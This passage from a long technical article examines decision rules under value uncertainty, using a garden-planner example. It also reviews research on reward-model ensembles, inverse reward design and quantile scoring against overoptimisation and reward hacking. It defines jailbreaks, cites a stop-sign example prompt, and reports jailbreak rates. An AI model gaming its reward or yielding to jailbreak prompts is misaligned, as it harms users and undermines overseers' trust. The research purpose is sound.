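where κ₃, the average cubed deviation from the mean, is negative when the bad tail is longer than the good one. In a normal distribution, κ₃ and all later terms are zero. Developers had treated λ as a number to tune by trial, and the formula ties it to β.

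Hahami and colleagues also derive a formula with the opposite sign, β ln E[exp(r/β)], from a standard Bayesian treatment of language model training. This formula rates uncertain answers *above* their average reward. The pessimism in the first formula therefore comes from assuming an adversary, not from Bayesian reasoning about an uncertain reward. Their β sets both the penalty on the adversary and the separate penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original. For simplicity, they use the same value for both, and they acknowledge that the two need not be equal.

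The variance shortcut can be badly wrong when the scores are not close to normal. The festival ground has a mean of 16 and a variance of 1,994, so at β = 20 the shortcut gives 16 − 1,994/40, or about −33.9, which is below the ground's worst possible score of −30. An agent using the shortcut would choose a sure −31 over the festival ground, even though the festival ground is better under every hypothesis. Raising the ground's best score from 100 to 200 would lower the shortcut's value to about −138, because variance penalises unexpectedly good results as heavily as bad ones. Adding the κ₃ term changes the original estimate from −33.9 to about +5.9, which is still far from the exact value of −7.8.

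The shortcut can also be too optimistic. At β = 10, it gives the paths and benches 1.5 points, so the planner prefers them to the gate, which gets 1. The exact formula gives the paths and benches 0.8, which puts the gate ahead. One of their five scores is far below the other four, and variance alone does not show that the long tail is on the bad side.

Hahami and colleagues illustrate the first failure with ten reward models, where eight rate a suspect answer highly and two flag it. When β is small, the shortcut falls below the lowest of the ten ratings. They still recommend the shortcut as the default for small groups of reward models, because so few models give poor estimates of the later terms. With small samples, the exact formula also overestimates the true value on average, and a single low rating can dominate it. But the shortcut depends on an estimate of the variance, which they calculate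 has a relative error of about 71% with five models. A planner that already has its hypotheses and probabilities in a table has no sampling problem, so it has no reason to use the shortcut.

All these rules also need the spread of ratings to reflect real uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues note that a single reward model trained in the standard way provides no measure of uncertainty, and that reward models can share mistakes. Experiments test how much protection groups of reward models give in practice.

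### Epstein's urns

The economist Larry Epstein attacked the foundations of the smooth model with a thought experiment. In Epstein (2010), *A Paradox for the “Smooth Ambiguity” Model of Preference*, a first urn holds three balls. One has the label r, and each of the others has the label b or g, in an unknown mix. Someone draws a ball from this urn, and its label determines the contents of a second urn:

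- Label r means one red, one blue and one green ball.
- Label b means one red and two blue.
- Label g means one red and two green.

People can bet on the label or on the colour of a ball from the second urn. Epstein expects people to show the pattern from Ellsberg's bets in both cases, preferring to bet on r over b and on red over blue. The smooth model appears to allow this pattern only for colours. The label determines which probabilities are correct for the second urn, and the model assumes that people maximise ordinary expected utility when they bet on which probabilities are correct. Epstein considers this backwards, because people know less about the labels than about the colours.

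Epstein's second argument concerns the separation of belief from attitude. Suppose the first urn holds 90 balls, 30 of them labelled r, and people then learn that it has at least 20 of each other label. A bet on blue should become more attractive because there is less ambiguity. But by symmetry, b and g were equally likely before the news and still are. If μ covers only the three labels, it has not changed, so φ must have changed. Epstein concludes that φ is not a stable trait of a person, and that researchers cannot justify measuring it with urns and then using it to explain stock markets.

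In *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012) reply that Epstein's list of possible states is too short to represent what people know. They use a first urn with six balls, two of them labelled r, and let μ cover the five possible mixes of the other four labels. A bet on r wins with probability 1/3 under every mix, while a bet on b wins with a probability between 0 and 2/3. A bet on red also wins with probability 1/3, and a bet on blue with a probability between 1/9 and 5/9. With a strictly concave φ, people prefer r to b and red to blue, and the preference is stronger for the labels, as Epstein thought it should be. News that both b and g are present rules out the two most extreme mixes, which changes μ but not φ.

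Epstein had anticipated this reply and objected that anyone free to add states to the list can explain away any result. Klibanoff and colleagues answer that the list must include whatever information people have, so an experimenter can settle the list before seeing their choices. That seems sufficient for urn experiments, where the experimenter controls the information. It gives less guidance to someone designing an agent that is unsure what humans value.

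The designer has to decide what φ should apply to. Suppose the planner has two equally credible models of how people make choices. One gives "garden as it always was" a 30% probability and festivals 10%, the other reverses these, and both give each remaining hypothesis 20%. The average is still the original 20% for every hypothesis. If φ applies to the scores under each hypothesis, the planner mends the gate at β = 10. If φ instead applies to the average score under each choice model, as the reply does with mixes of labels, the festival ground's averages are 3 and 29. Its certainty equivalent is then 9.2, against 3.8 for the paths and benches, so the planner builds the festival ground. The beliefs and β are the same in both cases, so separating belief from attitude does not determine how cautious the agent will be.

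Epstein's other thought experiment concerns mixing two bets on unrelated urns. To apply it to human values, suppose two actions each score 20 or 0 with equal probability, depending on two independent questions about what people want. Doing half of each scores 20, 10 or 0. Maxmin rates the mixture no higher than either action alone, because the worst case is still 0. The exponential rule at β = 10 values each action at 5.7 and the mixture at 7.6. Epstein doubts that mixing has any value here, while Klibanoff and colleagues think reducing the spread is sensible. Their view suits an agent that serves people over many separate questions, where a mixture makes it less likely that every guess is wrong.

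### Recovering the true hypothesis

Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, give the smooth model a foundation that does not use bets on which probabilities are correct. They require the candidate probabilities to be *identifiable*, which means that some function k of the state ω reveals the correct candidate:

p({ω : k(ω) = p}) = 1 for every candidate p.

The correct candidate can sometimes be discovered, as when the long-run frequency of heads reveals a coin's bias or someone opens an urn to see its contents. When such discovery is possible and the axioms hold, a person's choices uniquely determine φ, the candidates and her confidence in each, apart from harmless changes of scale. Otherwise, it is hard to see what evidence could reveal her confidence in each candidate, or why she should have beliefs about her beliefs but no further layer above those.

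Value hypotheses often fail this condition if the only evidence is behaviour. If two hypotheses predict the same probabilities for every observable choice, no amount of behavioural data can show which is true. The "garden as it always was" column and a copy with 40 points added to every score are such a pair, because the Bradley–Terry model depends only on differences between scores. Yet at β = 10, adding those points changes the smooth rule's choice from the gate to the paths and benches. Systematic errors in human choice cause a similar problem, since a person who wants quiet and chooses badly can behave like one who wants something else.

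A designer could formally meet the condition by including the correct value hypothesis in the description of the state, as Denti and Pomatto do with the contents of an urn. The function k would then return that hypothesis. But Denti and Pomatto assume that someone can check the urn's contents afterwards. A patient who has lived with a drug's side effects may be able to say how much they matter, which is close to such a check. If people are unsure what they ought to value, there may be no later observation that settles the question.

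A planner can still apply the smooth rule when its hypotheses are not identifiable, because its designer supplies the probabilities and β instead of inferring them from the planner's choices. But the designer loses a way to check those probabilities. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* adds that Denti and Pomatto do not sharply distinguish doubts about prior probabilities from doubts about the model that connects each hypothesis to the data. For the garden planner, that model is its account of how residents' values produce their choices. If a wrong account has made the planner overconfident, a concave φ has little effect because little uncertainty remains.

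## Whether scores from different value hypotheses can be compared

Adding 40 points to one column of the garden table changes what maxmin and the smooth rule recommend. We avoided this problem in the original table by assuming that ten points matter equally in every column. That assumption needs a defence, because a value hypothesis alone doesn't set a unit or a zero point for its scores.

The numbers in a value hypothesis represent a ranking of options, including gambles. If the ranking obeys the axioms of expected utility, the gap between X and Y equals the gap between Y and Z when Y for certain is as good as an even chance of X or Z. MacAskill and colleagues point out that such a ranking determines the numbers only up to a choice of scale, so multiplying them all by a positive constant, or adding the same constant to each, leaves the ranking unchanged. Under the festival hypothesis, for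 example, the playing fields (16) are about as good as a 15% chance of the festival ground (100) with the mended gate (1) otherwise, and this remains true if every score in the column is divided by ten.

Data on people's choices don't supply the missing unit. In the exponential model of human choice, the reliability κ and the reward r appear only as a product, so doubling r and halving κ gives the same predictions. A planner can fix the unit by assuming that κ is the same under every hypothesis, but then the planner can't distinguish a person who chooses carefully from one who has more at stake.

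### Two changes to the garden table

Suppose the planner divides every score under "festivals above all" by ten. The four actions then score 10, 1.6, 0.9 and 0.1 in that column. Alternatively, suppose it leaves that column alone and adds 50 to every score under "garden as it always was", which become 20, 25, 40 and 51. Neither change alters any preference under any hypothesis, but each changes what several rules recommend:

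| Rule | Original table | Festival column divided by ten | 50 added to the garden column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | A (festival ground) | C (paths and benches) | A |
| Median | B (playing fields) | C | A |
| Minimax regret | A | C | A |
| CVaR at 40% | D (mended gate) | D | C |
| Maxmin | D | D | C |
| Exponential smooth, β = 10 | D | D | C |

The posterior mean multiplies each score by the probability of its hypothesis, so a hypothesis whose scores differ less between actions affects the choice less, as if it were less probable. Dividing the festival column by ten has the same effect on the choice as cutting that hypothesis's probability from 20% to about 2.4%. Adding 50 to the garden column raises every action's mean by 10 and doesn't change their ranking.

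The second change affects maxmin the same way the extra 40 points did, because the paths and benches no longer have a negative score under any hypothesis. The first change doesn't affect maxmin's choice here, because dividing by ten can't turn a loss into a gain, so the gate is still the only action with no losses.

Both changes affect the median. Shrinking the festival column lowers the playing fields' median from 12 to 1.6, while the median for the paths and benches stays at 6. Raising the garden column makes the festival ground's worst score its second-best, so its median rises from 5 to 15, one point above the playing fields' median.

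### What sums and ranks require

Economists faced this problem when they tried to combine the utilities of different people. *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006) describes Amartya Sen's approach, which is to decide first which comparisons between people are meaningful. A rule must then give the same ranking for any two sets of numbers that agree on those comparisons. MacAskill and colleagues apply the idea to uncertainty by treating each theory as a person whose vote is weighted by the theory's probability.

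d’Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, worked out what several kinds of comparison allow. They assume that a rule must rank the options whatever the utilities are, that an option better for someone and worse for nobody ranks higher, and that the ranking of two options depends only on the utilities of those two. This last condition is called *independence*. In the table below, sᵢ stands for the scores under hypothesis i, and the results in the second and third rows also assume *anonymity*, under which it doesn't matter which person has which utility. With five equally likely hypotheses, anonymity is a natural requirement.

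| What the agent can compare across hypotheses | Changes that must not affect the ranking | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Replace sᵢ by αᵢ + λᵢsᵢ, with different constants for each i | Following a single hypothesis |
| Gains and losses | Replace sᵢ by αᵢ + λsᵢ, with the same λ for all | The sum of the scores |
| Levels | Replace sᵢ by m(sᵢ), with the same increasing m for all | The score at one fixed rank |

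The first row is a form of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, in which one person becomes a dictator. Knowing the relative sizes of the gaps between each person's own utilities doesn't change this result. Roberts explains that comparing two gaps takes at least three options, and independence restricts the rule to two.

A small example shows why an agent that can compare only gains across hypotheses ranks actions by their summed scores. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. One action scores 10 under the first and 0 under the second, and another scores 5 under both. The zero point under each hypothesis is arbitrary, so subtracting 5 from every score under the first can't change the ranking. The actions now score (5, 0) and (0, 5), which are mirror images, so anonymity makes them equally good. The agent therefore has no basis for preferring the second action for its even scores, because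 whether they are even depends on where the zeros are set.

The third row covers the quantile rules and maxmin. Roberts adds that if people with lower utility must count for at least as much as those with higher utility, the rule must use the lowest rank. D’Aspremont and Gevers derive a refinement of maxmin called *leximin*, which breaks ties in the lowest utility by comparing the second-lowest, and so on. Their derivation also requires that people who are indifferent between all the options have no influence on the ranking, a condition the median fails.

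d’Aspremont and Gevers prove that, without a shared unit, a shared zero adds nothing if it can move for everyone at once, because stretching each scale by a different factor around a distant shared point moves the scales up or down by different amounts. The planner’s zero, however, is the default, which doesn’t move, so the planner can at least tell gains from losses.

CVaR needs comparable levels to identify the worst scores and comparable units to average them. The exponential smooth rule needs both, and whoever sets β must also know how much one point matters. Roberts observes that if only levels and differences are comparable, a rule that ranks scores of (10, 10) and (8, 14) equally must also rank (9, 12) and (6, 18) equal to them, because halving or doubling the distances from 10 only changes the scale. The smooth rule doesn't rank them equally. When β is about 4.16, it values (8, 14)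 at 10, but (9, 12) at 10.2 and (6, 18) at 8.7. It becomes more cautious as the spread grows, which is part of its appeal.

### Equal ranges and equal variances

A common fix for the sensitivity Boutilier warned about is to give the best and worst outcomes fixed scores, such as 100 and 0, under every hypothesis. This works well if all the hypotheses agree on which outcomes are best and worst. A score of 70 then means that an outcome is exactly as good as a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst. In the garden example the hypotheses disagree, since the festival ground is the best action under two of them and the worst under two others.

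The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed equalising the ranges anyway, as a principle of fairness between moral theories. For the four actions, this gives averages of 55 for the paths and benches, 51 for the playing fields, 47 for the festival ground and 34 for the gate. Sen objected to the equivalent rule for comparing people's utilities because other systems are just as symmetrical, such as setting each person's worst option at 0 and the sum of their utilities for all the options at 1.

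Giving theories equal ranges can also give too much influence to a theory that sorts acts into two classes. MacAskill and colleagues describe someone with 1% confidence in an absolutist theory and 99% in a version of utilitarianism whose scale runs from forcing 10 billion people to live in agony to saving 10 billion lives. Equalising the ranges makes one lie as bad as forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. She then shouldn't lie to a murderer at the door to save her family, even if her confidence in absolutism were 0.000001%.

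MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance, by subtracting each theory's mean score and dividing by its standard deviation. This narrows the absolutist theory's range, because that theory puts most acts at one extreme or the other. They defend the method as the way to give theories "equal say", in the sense that each is equally far from a flat theory on which all options are equally good. But *intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, a forum post that checks five such methods against four conditions, finds that only equalising the ranges satisfies all four. Equalising the variance fails two, including indifference to cloned options. For example, listing the festival ground twice, with different coloured tents, changes the variance of every column but none of the ranges.

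Under both methods, the choice depends on which actions are available. With all four available, equal variance also picks the paths and benches. If the council rules out mending the gate, which came last under both methods, both switch to the playing fields. Both violate independence because they estimate a hypothesis's unit from that hypothesis's scores for other options.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* proves that any method of this kind that rescales within a single decision can lead to cycles. With only two options, rescaling makes the gap between their scores the same under every hypothesis, so the choice becomes a majority vote weighted by probability. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, a manager assigns 30% probability to a view that ranks three job applicants A, B, C, 30% to one that ranks them B, C, A, and 40% to one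 that ranks them C, A, B. In pairwise choices, A beats B by 70% to 30%, B beats C by 60% to 40%, and C beats A by 70% to 30%.

The article therefore recommends rescaling scores over all the decisions the agent might face, weighted by the agent's prior probability of facing each one. This avoids the cycles and lets a decision matter more under some hypotheses than others. The article acknowledges that an agent will often have very little idea where an option falls in such a distribution, and presents the method as a standard of correct choice, not a procedure to follow.

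Rescaling over more decisions still makes every hypothesis equally important overall. MacAskill and colleagues compare a utilitarianism that counts only humans with one that also counts animals. The obvious comparison gives 100 human lives the same value in both. But if the second theory gives a world with those humans and 800 animals a value of 500, equalising the ranges over the possible worlds makes the 100 humans worth only a fifth as much in the second theory as in the first. They accept equal variance as a way to act when theories can't be compared, but reject it as an account of how theories compare.

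When an agent serves one person, equalising the ranges or variances of the hypotheses' scores removes information about how strongly she feels. Suppose one hypothesis is that she mildly prefers quiet and another is that she strongly prefers it, and both imply the same ranking of every gamble. Equalising gives both the same scores, so the agent would take as large a risk for the mild preference as for the strong one.

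### Money and other shared measures

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues use money equivalents, which stay the same when someone rescales or shifts a column. The garden planner could apply any of the rules to money equivalents like these, not only maxmin.

The drawback of this repair is that a dollar now counts equally under every hypothesis. Suppose $10,000 for the town is worth one point under the first four hypotheses but five points under the festival hypothesis, perhaps because festival lovers would spend it on bands. The average values are then $25,600 for the paths and benches, $8,400 for the gate, $0 for the festival ground and −$1,600 for the playing fields. If points were comparable, the conversion would have cut the influence of the festival hypothesis to a fifth, only because money is more useful when that hypothesis is true.

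The exchange rate between two theories' units can also depend on where along a shared measure they are matched. MacAskill and colleagues show this with utilitarianism and prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. In their example, a drug would give each of two people nine more years of life. Under utilitarianism, each person's gain is worth 9. If the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length, the gain is worth √25 − √16 = 1 for someone who has lived 16 years, but only √73 − √64, or about 0.54, for someone who has lived 64. One prioritarian unit therefore equals 9 utilitarian units if the theories are matched on the first person's gain, but about 16.5 if they are matched on the second's. The same problem arises with money whenever its value levels off faster under one hypothesis than under another.

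A third hypothesis can sometimes make two others comparable. In another of MacAskill and colleagues' cases, Abel is unsure whether pleasure, achievement or both have value, but he is certain how they trade off if both do. He can use that trade-off to compare the theory that only pleasure has value with the theory that only achievement does. The garden planner could likewise use the trade-off between quiet and festivals in "a bit of everything" to compare the hypothesis that only quiet matters with the hypothesis that only festivals do. This assumes that quiet matters as much to someone who values nothing else as to someone who values many things, which may be false.

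### Choosing a reference point

Worst-case planning needs a common zero point for the scores, even if their units are already comparable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues encountered this problem when they planned for the worst case over reward functions sampled from the posterior. Their reward functions add up weighted *features*, such as how much grass a route crosses. They point out that if one of two actions has features that are all zero, it scores zero under every set of weights. The robot then chooses that action unless the other is better under every set of weights.

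The garden shows how much depends on which action is the reference. Subtracting the reference action's scores from every action's under each hypothesis gives the reference a score of 0 throughout. Since no action beats another under all five hypotheses, every other action has a negative lowest score. Maxmin therefore always chooses the reference, whether that is the festival ground, the playing fields or any other action. The posterior mean makes the same choice whichever action is the reference.

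Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three baselines:

- *The initial state.* The robot's starting position scores zero under every reward function. When the reward estimates vary widely, the robot stays where it is or tries to. This corresponds to the planner's default.
- *The training features.* The zero is the average set of features that the robot would produce by following the written reward function in the environment its designer had in mind. A robot in doubt then tries to reproduce the behaviour that the designer expected.
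- *The reward available across all trajectories.* A trajectory is a complete course of behaviour, written ξ, with features φ(ξ). For each set of weights wᵢ, the robot subtracts cᵢ = log ∫ exp(wᵢ·φ(ξ)) dξ. It then favours behaviour that compares well with the alternatives under every reward function.

The third baseline is closely related to minimax regret. When the scores are far apart, the largest term dominates the sum of exponentials, so the logarithm of the sum is close to the highest score. With this baseline, maxmin selects the festival ground from the four garden actions, as minimax regret does.

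The training features worked best as a baseline in a preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between their training and test environments, where the robot could usually find a route like the ones it already knew. They expect the right baseline to depend on the situation. Familiar behavior is a sensible baseline when it was acceptable before and is still available. If the old garden is already falling into the river, leaving it alone is a poor zero point. None of the three baselines sets the units, which still depend on how the agent's prior scales the weights.

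### If no comparison exists

Some philosophers think that moral theories are never comparable, and John Broome thinks that they almost never are. Their most general argument is that a theory consists of a ranking of prospects, so its unit of value is arbitrary. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this argument would also rule out comparisons between moral views that make sense, such as saying that Laura once thought stealing from large companies was mildly wrong and now finds it outrageous. They conclude that some theories are comparable and others may not be.

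They also suggest treating the scale as one more unknown, by spreading probability over versions of a theory that differ only in how much is at stake. This still requires a common standard. Suppose the planner thinks the festival column is equally likely to be on the right scale or ten times too large. If it holds the other four columns fixed, the festival ground averages 7 and the paths and benches average 3.2. If it instead holds the festival column fixed and treats the other four as equally likely to be right or ten times too small, the festival ground averages −2 and the paths and benches average 13.9. The planner has the same doubt about the ratio between the scales in both cases, but its choice depends on which scale it treats as certain.

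If the hypotheses share no common standard, the posterior mean cannot be calculated. For theories that supply only rankings, MacAskill and colleagues replace it with the Borda count. Under each hypothesis, an action gets one point for each action it beats, and these points are averaged using the hypotheses' probabilities as weights. In the garden example, the playing fields tie with the paths and benches at 1.8 points, ahead of the festival ground with 1.4 and the gate with 1. MacAskill and colleagues prefer the Borda count to rules that always choose the option that wins every pairwise vote when there is one, because under those rules greater confidence in a theory can lead to a choice that is worse according to that theory. But the Borda count ignores how strong the preferences are, and removing one action can change how it ranks the others. Removing the gate, for example, breaks the tie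 in favour of the playing fields.

The quantile and maxmin rules also lose their rankings, but comparing each action with the default of doing nothing still serves part of their purpose. The planner makes this comparison within each hypothesis, so the result doesn't depend on units. It can still say that the gate is an improvement with probability 100%, the paths and benches with probability 80%, and the other two with probability 60%. It can also require an action to be an improvement under every hypothesis, which again selects the gate. But it can't weigh a small chance of severe harm against a larger chance of mild harm, so CVaR and the smooth rule are of little use.

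An agent can also put off comparing scores across value hypotheses. *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for cases where the people supplying preference comparisons belong to unlabelled groups with different values. The method trains a set of reward functions or policies instead of a single compromise. It puts the recorded comparisons in random order and discards the candidates that get the first one wrong, then the second, and so on, skipping any comparison that every remaining candidate gets wrong. Repeating this with new orders keeps candidates that suit different groups, without weighing one group's gain against another's loss.

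Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues suggest that a system could later use a few examples from a user to pick a policy from the set. That works for a chatbot that can answer each person differently, but the town has only one garden. All four actions would stay on the planner's list because none is worse than another under every hypothesis.

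## Does caution prevent harm when the learned objective is wrong?

In the garden example, one of the planner's five hypotheses is true. A system that learns its objective from data might not have a true hypothesis, and it may have to evaluate actions that the data hardly cover. A cautious rule should still help if the system's hypotheses disagree about the harmful actions. Researchers have tested this with a simulated robot and, since 2023, with language models.

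### A robot that had never met lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) used the lava example in experiments with a simulated robot that had to cross a grid to reach a target. The map that its designer had in mind was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The designer's reward function was written without lava in mind, but the true one penalised it. The researchers wrote both functions, so the experiments had no human participants.

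One robot maximised the designer's function as written. Another treated that function as evidence, drew a sample of reward functions from the posterior, and planned for the worst case in the sample. The researchers counted the runs in which each robot entered lava, in four versions of the task:

- *Side effects.* The robot can detect lava, but the designer's function gives it an arbitrary value.
- *Reward hacking.* The robot has two sets of sensors that agree during training. In the test, lava looks like grass to one set and like the target to the other.
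- *Raw observations.* The robot has no lava detector and sees each cell as a list of 50 numbers. The designer fits a reward function to 1,000 examples of the familiar terrain.
- *Classifier.* Software first labels every cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depends on the label.

The cautious robot reliably avoided lava in the first two versions, where the literal robot often drove into it. The cautious robot did about as well with raw observations. The classifier version was much harder for both robots. The classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as the target, and the cautious robot had trouble working out which rewards were uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show the lava rates in a bar chart without stating the figures.

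This experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the worst-case rule. The cautious robot used both a posterior and the worst-case rule, the literal robot used neither, and no robot planned with the posterior mean. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the mean out because it ignores the spread of the posterior.

They did compare two versions of the worst case. The robot can find the sampled reward function that is worst for a whole route, or it can find the worst one separately for each cell:

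- Whole route: min over w of Σₜ r_w(sₜ)
- Cell by cell: Σₜ min over w of r_w(sₜ)

Here sₜ is the cell the robot occupies at step t, and r_w is the reward function with weights w. Suppose one sampled function gives lava −5 and swamp +3, and another gives the reverse. A route that crosses one cell of each scores −2 under both functions, so its worst case is −2. The cell-by-cell method uses each cell's lowest reward, −5, and therefore scores the route −10, which is not its score under either function.

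The cell-by-cell method was nevertheless substantially more robust. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this was because they had only a limited sample from the posterior. With the whole-route method, a single sampled function has to give low values to every dangerous terrain at once, while with the cell-by-cell method, the low value for each terrain can come from a different function.

Both methods depend on what the robot can represent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot represented terrain only by its red, green and blue values, probably no weighting of those values would come close to the true reward function.

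### Ensembles of reward models

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models trained for the same task. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained an ensemble of five on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They tested the three ways of combining ratings that the exponential smooth formula unites: the average, the lowest rating, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

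Human ratings are expensive, so Coste and colleagues replaced human judges with a large "gold" reward model of 7 billion parameters, a method that Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton had introduced. The gold model labels pairs of answers, much smaller reward models learn from those labels, and the gold model then rates the answers that the small models score highly. In half of the tests, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels, because human raters disagree about that often.

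The simplest way to use a reward model is *best-of-n sampling*, in which a language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest rating. Coste and colleagues tested values of n up to 12,500. With correct labels, all three ensemble methods improved the final gold rating by about 30% over a single reward model. With noisy labels, the improvement was up to 75%, but using the average rating led to overoptimisation, while using the lowest rating or the variance penalty did not.

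The cautious methods were less successful when the researchers used reinforcement learning to change the language model itself. They reduced overoptimisation, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original language model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times larger, which made the final answers noticeably worse. The cautious methods had their clearest advantage over a single model when the penalty was small.

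Coste and colleagues also measured how much the five reward models disagreed during training. With noisy labels, the variance of their ratings grew about 2.5-fold when the language model maximised the average, but only by about 20% under the variance penalty. This suggests that the language model trained on the average was finding answers that some of the reward models overrated. Using four reward models instead of three made a noticeable difference, but adding a fifth made little.

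A small example shows which errors each method can correct. Suppose all five models correctly rate a good answer 2. A bad answer has a true value of 1, but any model with a certain error rates it 11. The system picks the bad answer whenever that answer's combined rating is above 2.

| Rule | Good answer | Bad answer, one model wrong | Bad answer, four wrong | Bad answer, all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
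| Average | 2 | 3 | 9 | 11 |
| Median | 2 | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| Average minus half the variance | 2 | −5 | 1 | 11 |
| Exponential smooth, β = 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 11 |
| Lowest rating | 2 | 1 | 1 | 11 |

One faulty model is enough to make the average favor the bad answer. The median works only when most of the models are right. Using the lowest rating works as long as one model is right, and so does the exponential rule if β is below about 0.62. When all five models make the same mistake, every rule picks the bad answer.

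### Errors that every hypothesis shares

Let r*(y) be the true value of answer y, and write reward model i's rating as

rᵢ(y) = r*(y) + b(y) + eᵢ(y),

where b is an error that all the models share and eᵢ is the error peculiar to model i. The variance of the ratings depends only on the eᵢ, so it gives no sign of b. Adding the same amount to every rating also raises the average, every quantile, CVaR, the lowest rating and the exponential smooth value by exactly that amount. The whole of b therefore passes into the combined rating, whichever of these rules the system uses.

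A more cautious setting subtracts more when the models disagree, but no setting subtracts anything when they all agree. A system that has only the ratings can't distinguish five models that are right from five that are wrong in the same way.

Adding models doesn't solve this. If each model's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of K models has an error variance of

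σ² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/K].

With a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance to 60% of a single model's, and no number of models can reduce it below 50%. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that as an ensemble grows, the trained language model approaches the one that is best for the ensemble's mean reward. If that mean is correct, a larger ensemble reduces overoptimisation, but if it is systematically biased, the language model optimises the bias.

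Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found such shared errors in practice. They tested ensembles of reward models both for choosing among finished answers and for reinforcement learning. Reward models trained on the same data often disagreed about new answers, so training a language model to score well on one did not necessarily raise its score on another. Both kinds of ensemble they tested reduced this problem and did better than a single reward model. Ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs, the long first stage in which a network learns from general text, than when the members differed only in later fine-tuning.

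Even the more varied ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues describe several kinds that remained because all the members made similar errors. Coste and colleagues used less varied ensembles, whose members shared a pretrained network and training data and differed only in the starting values of the final layer and the order of the data.

Hahami and colleagues report that, in work by Eisenstein and colleagues, using an ensemble's lowest rating sometimes did worse than using the average when the ensemble was small or its members' errors were correlated. They explain that using only the lowest rating discards everything the other members could contribute. They add that the average is nearly optimal when a heavy penalty already keeps the language model close to the original, which fits the finding that the cautious methods gained most under a small penalty.

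Tests with a gold model also leave out an important source of shared error: human raters can be wrong in consistent ways. The gold model both labels the training data and scores the results, so its labels count as correct except where the researchers reverse them at random. If human raters tend to prefer long answers to accurate ones, every reward model trained on their choices may learn the same preference, and the whole ensemble will then score long answers too highly.

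### Scoring answers by a low quantile

In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a quantile rule on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which human raters compared pairs of chatbot answers. For half of the data, raters chose the more helpful and honest answer, and for the other half, the less harmful one. The reward model had no information about which criterion the raters had used.

*Jailbreaks* are prompts that exploit the conflict between these two aims to get a chatbot to help with something it should refuse. One example is a request for a Wikipedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. Siththaranjan and colleagues collected pairs of answers to such prompts, one safe and one harmful, and measured the jailbreak rate, which is how often a reward model rated the harmful answer higher. They also measured how often the model agreed with human raters about which of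 two answers to a harmless prompt was more helpful.

Their *distributional* reward models predict a range of values for each answer. One version predicts a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and learns from comparisons through the formula

P(a preferred to b) = Φ( (μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version, called categorical, gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced values, so the distribution can have any shape. In both cases, the researchers compared scoring answers by the mean with scoring them by the 1% quantile.

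The 1% quantile of a normal distribution is about μ − 2.33σ. Suppose a harmful answer is helpful but dangerous, so it has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, while a refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but its 1% quantile is −2.7, lower than the refusal's −1.3.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues later ran the same test on two sets of reward functions, using the 10% quantile as the cautious score. One set came from a Bayesian posterior and the other from their own method, which keeps reward functions that suit different groups of raters. The table combines the results of both papers.

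| Reward model | Scoring | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | Single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | Single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, all data | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution | 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical distribution | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
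| Categorical distribution | 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |
| Bayesian posterior | Mean | 28.3% | 67.5% |
| Bayesian posterior | 10% quantile | 27.8% | 50.4% |
| Set suited to different groups | Mean | 17.6% | 66.1% |
| Set suited to different groups | 10% quantile | 15.0% | 65.7% |

Scoring the categorical model by its 1% quantile instead of its mean cut the jailbreak rate by more than half without reducing helpfulness. Part of that gain only offset a weakness, since both distributional models did worse than the standard model when scored by the mean. Compared with the standard model, the categorical model scored by the 1% quantile reduced the jailbreak rate from 25.1% to 13.4% but lost two percentage points of helpfulness accuracy.

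With the Bayesian posterior, caution barely changed the jailbreak rate and lowered helpfulness accuracy to about chance. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues blame the Bradley–Terry model behind that posterior, which doesn't allow for raters whose preferences conflict. The reward functions in their own set disagreed in more useful ways. Even using the mean of that set gave a lower jailbreak rate than using the 1% quantile of the normal-distribution model, so the choice of hypotheses mattered at least as much as the choice of rule.

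Siththaranjan and colleagues could also detect the conflict without knowing which question each rater had answered. They calculated the share of the variation in value that the answers themselves explain:

r² = Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + average σ²).

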